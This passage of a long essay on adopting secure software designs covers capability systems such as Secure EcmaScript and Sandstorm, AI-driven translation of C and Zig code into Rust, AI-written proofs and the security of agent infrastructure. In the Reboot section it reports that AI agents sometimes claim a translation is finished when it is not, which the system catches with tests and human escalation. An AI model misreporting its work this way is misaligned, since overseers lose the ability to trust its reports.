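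None of the bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, with one Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version, which would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid differing state rules. The revised bill, like the other two, would leave stronger state laws in place.

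The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. The argument from time therefore applies to legislation as well as to technical research. For most of that period, oversight would still depend on state laws, foreign rules and companies' commitments.

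## Building a replacement inside existing systems

Engineers can start using a new design long before the old system is gone. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) recommend growing secure systems inside the insecure ones people already use, a strategy they call "genetic takeover". Their paper is about catastrophic risks from advanced technology, and it treats secure computers as a precondition for reducing those risks.

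### How a genetic takeover is supposed to work

The term comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that early life stored its hereditary information in clay crystals until molecules such as DNA developed alongside them and took over. In computing, the new system has to coexist with the old one, and be useful and competitive while the old one still dominates. Once the new system is widespread, people can switch to it and the old one becomes obsolete.

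Peterson and colleagues start from the premise that engineers have known most of the techniques for secure computing, including capabilities, since the 1960s and 1970s. They see adoption as the obstacle, because a software industry worth trillions of dollars is built on insecure foundations. They are mostly right about the principles, but practical versions came much later. The seL4 proof dates from 2009 and CaMeL from 2025.

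The main example is the personal computer. Mainframes and the software written for them seemed permanently entrenched, but personal computers did different jobs at first, so they did not have to compete. In the adoption model, a person who bought one gained more than it cost, whatever the mainframe owners did. But personal computers did not win on security. Early ones running MS-DOS lacked the protection between programs that mainframes already had. The example shows that a newcomer can displace an entrenched system, but not that better security is enough to do it.

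Coexistence can also drag on for decades, as it has with IPv4 and IPv6.

Peterson and colleagues predict that organisations will respond to a major breach by putting more effort into familiar methods, not by making the change that some people expect a disaster to force. They reason that familiar methods count as best practice, while anything else looks too experimental for an emergency. The response to the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar partly supports this prediction. Browser makers responded with Certificate Transparency, which strengthened the existing system of certificate authorities without replacing it. But they also expect such familiar methods to fail, whereas Certificate Transparency has exposed unauthorised certificates.

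The paper lists six promising projects, none of which had wide industry adoption in 2017. Capsicum, CHERI and seL4 have since found limited uses. The other three were the Monte programming language, Secure EcmaScript and Sandstorm.

### Secure EcmaScript

Secure EcmaScript (SES) adds capabilities to JavaScript, whose official name is ECMAScript. Miller helped design SES, so the paper partly recommends his own work. A JavaScript application usually includes many packages by outside developers, and even a small utility package normally has the same powers as the rest of the application. The packages also share built-in objects, such as the one that defines how lists behave, so a malicious package can interfere with all the other packages by altering these objects.

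SES closes both routes. Its "lockdown" function freezes the built-in objects. The application then runs each package in a compartment that starts without access to the network or the web page, and passes in only what the package needs. TC39's *Draft Proposal for SES (Secure EcmaScript)* gives the example of two plugins that share a counter. One receives a function that can only add to it, and the other a function that can only subtract. In ordinary JavaScript, either plugin could use its function to reach and tamper with the built-in objects.

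TC39, the committee that standardises JavaScript, still lists SES at Stage 1, which means it considers the idea worth exploring. Parts of the proposal date from 2016. In *What is the current status of SES, tinySES and Jessie?*, Kris Kowal called the text "very stale" and said that its supporters had renamed the project Hardened JavaScript and planned to advance it in separate pieces.

Developers could use SES without waiting for the committee because it also exists as a library. npm's *SES* page says that most existing JavaScript libraries can run on it. MetaMask, a widely used cryptocurrency wallet, uses SES for its plugins and for LavaMoat, a tool that uses a policy file to limit what each package can access. A package whose policy allows network access can still misuse that access, so OtterSec's *How to survive supply-chain attacks* overstates the protection when it claims that malware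 in a package cannot compromise an application that uses LavaMoat.

A wallet maker has an unusually good reason to adopt SES, because one bad package could empty its customers' accounts. Most developers have less to lose and would still have to maintain a policy. SES meets the conditions for coexistence, but after ten years it has not begun to replace ordinary JavaScript.

### Sandstorm

Sandstorm let people run web applications on their own server, with each document in a separate container and capabilities controlling who could access it. It began as a start-up in 2014, funded by crowdfunding and later venture capital. By 2017 thousands of servers were running it, but the company had run out of money. Its co-founder, Varda (2017), blamed the unfinished product and his team's inexperience in selling to large companies. Hundreds of organisations had tried the business version, but Varda (2024)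 put total sales at two, worth a four-figure sum.

Most of the team joined Cloudflare, and volunteers gradually took over Sandstorm. The system was meant to replace insecure software, but its own installed base then made it hard to update. It depended on a very old version of a database, which Varda could not upgrade without putting at risk the thousands of installations that updated automatically.

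It also had security flaws, as Dovrolis would have expected of a new design. *forSharingAccidentally* (Weisz, 2025) describes tokens that some analytics applications placed in public web pages. The applications' developers assumed that a token could only submit data, but by default it carried all the rights of the user who created it, so any visitor could open the analytics. A capability system protects people only if it grants narrow capabilities. The project stopped accepting new applications that leave a token's role unspecified.

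Sandstorm's ideas have spread further than the product. At Cloudflare, Varda built Workers, a service that runs customers' code and uses capabilities to control what that code can reach. Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) introduced a protocol descended from the one Sandstorm used. A program that logs in receives an unforgeable object that carries the user's rights. The new protocol works over ordinary web connections in all major browsers, though Cloudflare called it highly experimental.

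Cloudflare also lets one program start another in a sandbox and choose which services it can call. In *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, Varda (2025) considers this the right model for AI agents and the code they write, and easier than filtering their traffic. He has an interest in saying so, but the design does match the narrow permissions that CapScope and AgentCap give to agents. In autumn 2026 Cloudflare bought Deno, which makes a rival JavaScript system, partly to help people run Workers applications on their own machines, according to Willison (2026). Sandstorm had a similar goal. Capabilities were adopted more widely as a feature of a service customers already wanted than as the main reason to buy a new one.

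### Translating old code with AI

Replacing an existing system with a safer one would be easier if rewriting software took less work. Large rewrites have a bad reputation because they take years, and the old program still needs maintenance in the meantime. AI has made some of these rewrites faster.

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, tested a system called Reboot on six interpreters, programs that run code written in another language. Rust is a language whose compiler rejects most of the memory faults that are common in C. Reboot works in stages:

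1. AI agents remove features from the C program a few at a time, testing each smaller version. For one JavaScript interpreter, they ended with a version that could only print text.
2. They translate the smallest version into Rust.
3. They restore the features in Rust, again testing each version before going on.

Agents sometimes report that they have finished when they have not, so other parts of the system compile the code, run the tests and report problems back to the agent. If an agent keeps making the same false claim, Reboot requests human help.

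The programs had 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, or at most about 30 cents a line. People intervened 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time. To test the security benefit, the team put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter before translating it. The Rust version had none of the memory faults among them.

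A company could not simply replace the original C programs with Reboot's six translations. All six passed every test that Reboot had been given, but only 62 to 92% of the tests it had not been given. The tests it was given exercised 74 to 88% of the C code, so even a fairly thorough set missed many errors. Most of the translations were also slower, typically taking 1.28 to 1.51 times as long to run as the originals.

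The rewrite of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, shows what is possible with better tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, into Rust. It took 11 days, and he estimated that a small team would have needed a year. At one point 64 copies of Claude were working in parallel, and two others, told to find faults, checked each change. Bun's tests make about a million checks and are written in a third language, so the same tests could be run on both the old and new versions.

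Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, says the work cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Users found 19 new faults after the switch, all of which have been fixed. Memory use in one benchmark fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. But about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee memory safety, and Bun still relies on large libraries written in C and C++.

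The Ladybird web browser had a similar advantage. Its developer used AI to translate part of its JavaScript engine into 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks, and required the output to match the C++ version's byte for byte. Willison (2026) quotes the developer's estimate that the work would have taken months by hand.

Sumner replaced all of Bun's Zig code at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed temporary code to connect the old and new code. Users received the new version as an update to the program they already had. AI therefore makes it practical for one organisation to switch everything at once (a "flag day"), much as central control did for the ARPANET.

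All these projects could use the old program as a reference for what the new one should do, but a redesign that changes behaviour has no such reference. A Rust copy of Tymshare's compiler would avoid many memory faults, but it would still overwrite the billing file if a user named that file as the output. AI has reduced the work of translating software more than the work of deciding what authority each part should have.

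### AI and proofs about software

Tests can miss errors that a mathematical proof would rule out. But a proof like seL4's takes years of expert work, far too much for most products. AI is well suited to writing these proofs because an ordinary program checks every step and accepts only a valid proof, however many times the model fails.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave AI models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results came before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem,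 so current models probably do better. However, the tasks were mostly small programs, whereas an operating system has many parts whose proofs depend on one another.

The benchmark also supplied the specifications, which someone has to write in practice. Suppose a company wants proof that Dana's assistant will send files only to approved people. If the specification counts every address in her notes as approved, the assistant can send the report to the outsider and the proof will still be correct. AI can draft specifications too, but a person who knows what Dana wants has to check them.

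### What AI does not make much cheaper

In the adoption model, cheaper programming lowers the cost, c. If programming makes up 7 of the 10 units and AI reduces that part by 90%, the cost falls to 3.7. With n = 25 and s = 0, critical mass drops from 40% to about 15%, but the first adopter still bears a cost of 3.7 and gains nothing. With s = 4, the benefit now exceeds the cost even for the first adopter. AI therefore helps most where a design already offers some benefit to those who adopt it alone.

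The remaining 3 units stand for costs that AI reduces much less:

- **Testing.** Someone has to establish that the tests cover what users depend on. Reboot's results show how misleading a perfect score can be.
- **Certification.** Regulators approve software for aircraft and medical devices on the basis of detailed evidence. A manufacturer that replaces the code has to produce much of it again, even if the device behaves exactly as before.
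- **Hardware.** AI can adapt programs for CHERI, but a company still has to make the chips and customers have to buy them.
- **Habits.** People have to learn any new way of working. The phone file picker avoided this by granting access through a choice that users were making anyway.

Coordination also remains a problem. An AI agent could sign a domain's records in seconds, but DNSSEC would not protect the domain until its registry published the DS record.

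### The cost of keeping old software

AI also affects the comparison by finding flaws in old code. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

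If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, they would exploit about 1,400 of the 100,000, more than twice as many as the year before. Maintainers also have to assess the rest, since they cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will use. But many of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so the software has not become twice as faulty. If maintainers fix the flaws AI finds, old software could become safer.

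So far, maintainers have fixed flaws much more slowly than AI has found them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports may have been recent and a ledger can lag behind the repairs.

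Whether this favours replacement depends on how AI changes the number of flaws, the cost of repairing each one, and the cost of a replacement. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a year handling flaws in an old program that it expects to need for five more years, and a replacement would cost $300,000. Keeping the program is cheaper, at $250,000. If the number of flaws doubles, keeping it costs $500,000 and replacement becomes cheaper. But if AI also halves the cost of each repair, keeping it costs $250,000 again, and the company would replace it only if AI had also cut the cost of replacement below that amount. Automated repair could therefore prolong the life of old software, as NAT did for IPv4.

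Unlike repair, translating a program into a safer language prevents a whole class of faults, including ones nobody has found yet. The case for translation is therefore strongest for old programs that handle untrusted input, have good tests and keep producing memory faults, and Bun met all three conditions.

### Is agent infrastructure still young enough to replace?

Systems built for AI agents have had less time to become entrenched, so switching to a better design may still be easy. Some of the groundwork is unfinished. Working groups at the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, are maintaining a shared glossary and developing a benchmark for secure operation. Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and Microsoft's data labels for agents are experimental.

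But the installed base is growing quickly. At the average rate of MCP's first fifteen months, a year's delay would add about 56,000 potential servers for a new design to replace or work with. Companies are also starting to trust agents with money. The Block's *MetaMask debuts Agent Wallet giving AI bots self-custody access to Ethereum* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents trade cryptocurrency within limits the user sets. Changing how such a wallet grants authority later could affect users' funds.

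Much of the infrastructure agents use is old. Dana's assistant reaches her mail through OAuth and finds websites through DNS, and its makers cannot replace either. The argument that agent systems are still young applies to the layer between the model and these older services, where one developer can often change the software without outside help.

Another objection is that this layer changes too fast for anyone to design a lasting replacement. MCP's change logs support this objection. The protocol had four dated versions in its first thirteen months. The March 2025 version added a way to send several requests in one batch, and the June 2025 version removed it. New protocols also keep appearing. DL News reported in late 2025 that, within about a month, Coinbase and Cloudflare had set up a foundation to promote a payment protocol that agents can use, and Ethereum developers had published a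 protocol that lets agents find and vet each other.

Frequent change is a good reason not to freeze message formats or discovery methods yet, but it also gets developers used to updating their software. Security improvements can arrive in updates they would have installed anyway, provided that they eventually switch off the old version. Nearly all the servers in one test mishandled MCP's fallback for registering agent software, which shows the risk of leaving old versions in place.

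Permission rules depend less on a protocol's details. A rule that an agent may pay only three named suppliers, up to $500 each, means the same whichever version of MCP carries the request. A developer who enforces the rule in separate code between the agent and its tools can keep it when the protocol changes, though they may have to rewrite the connection.
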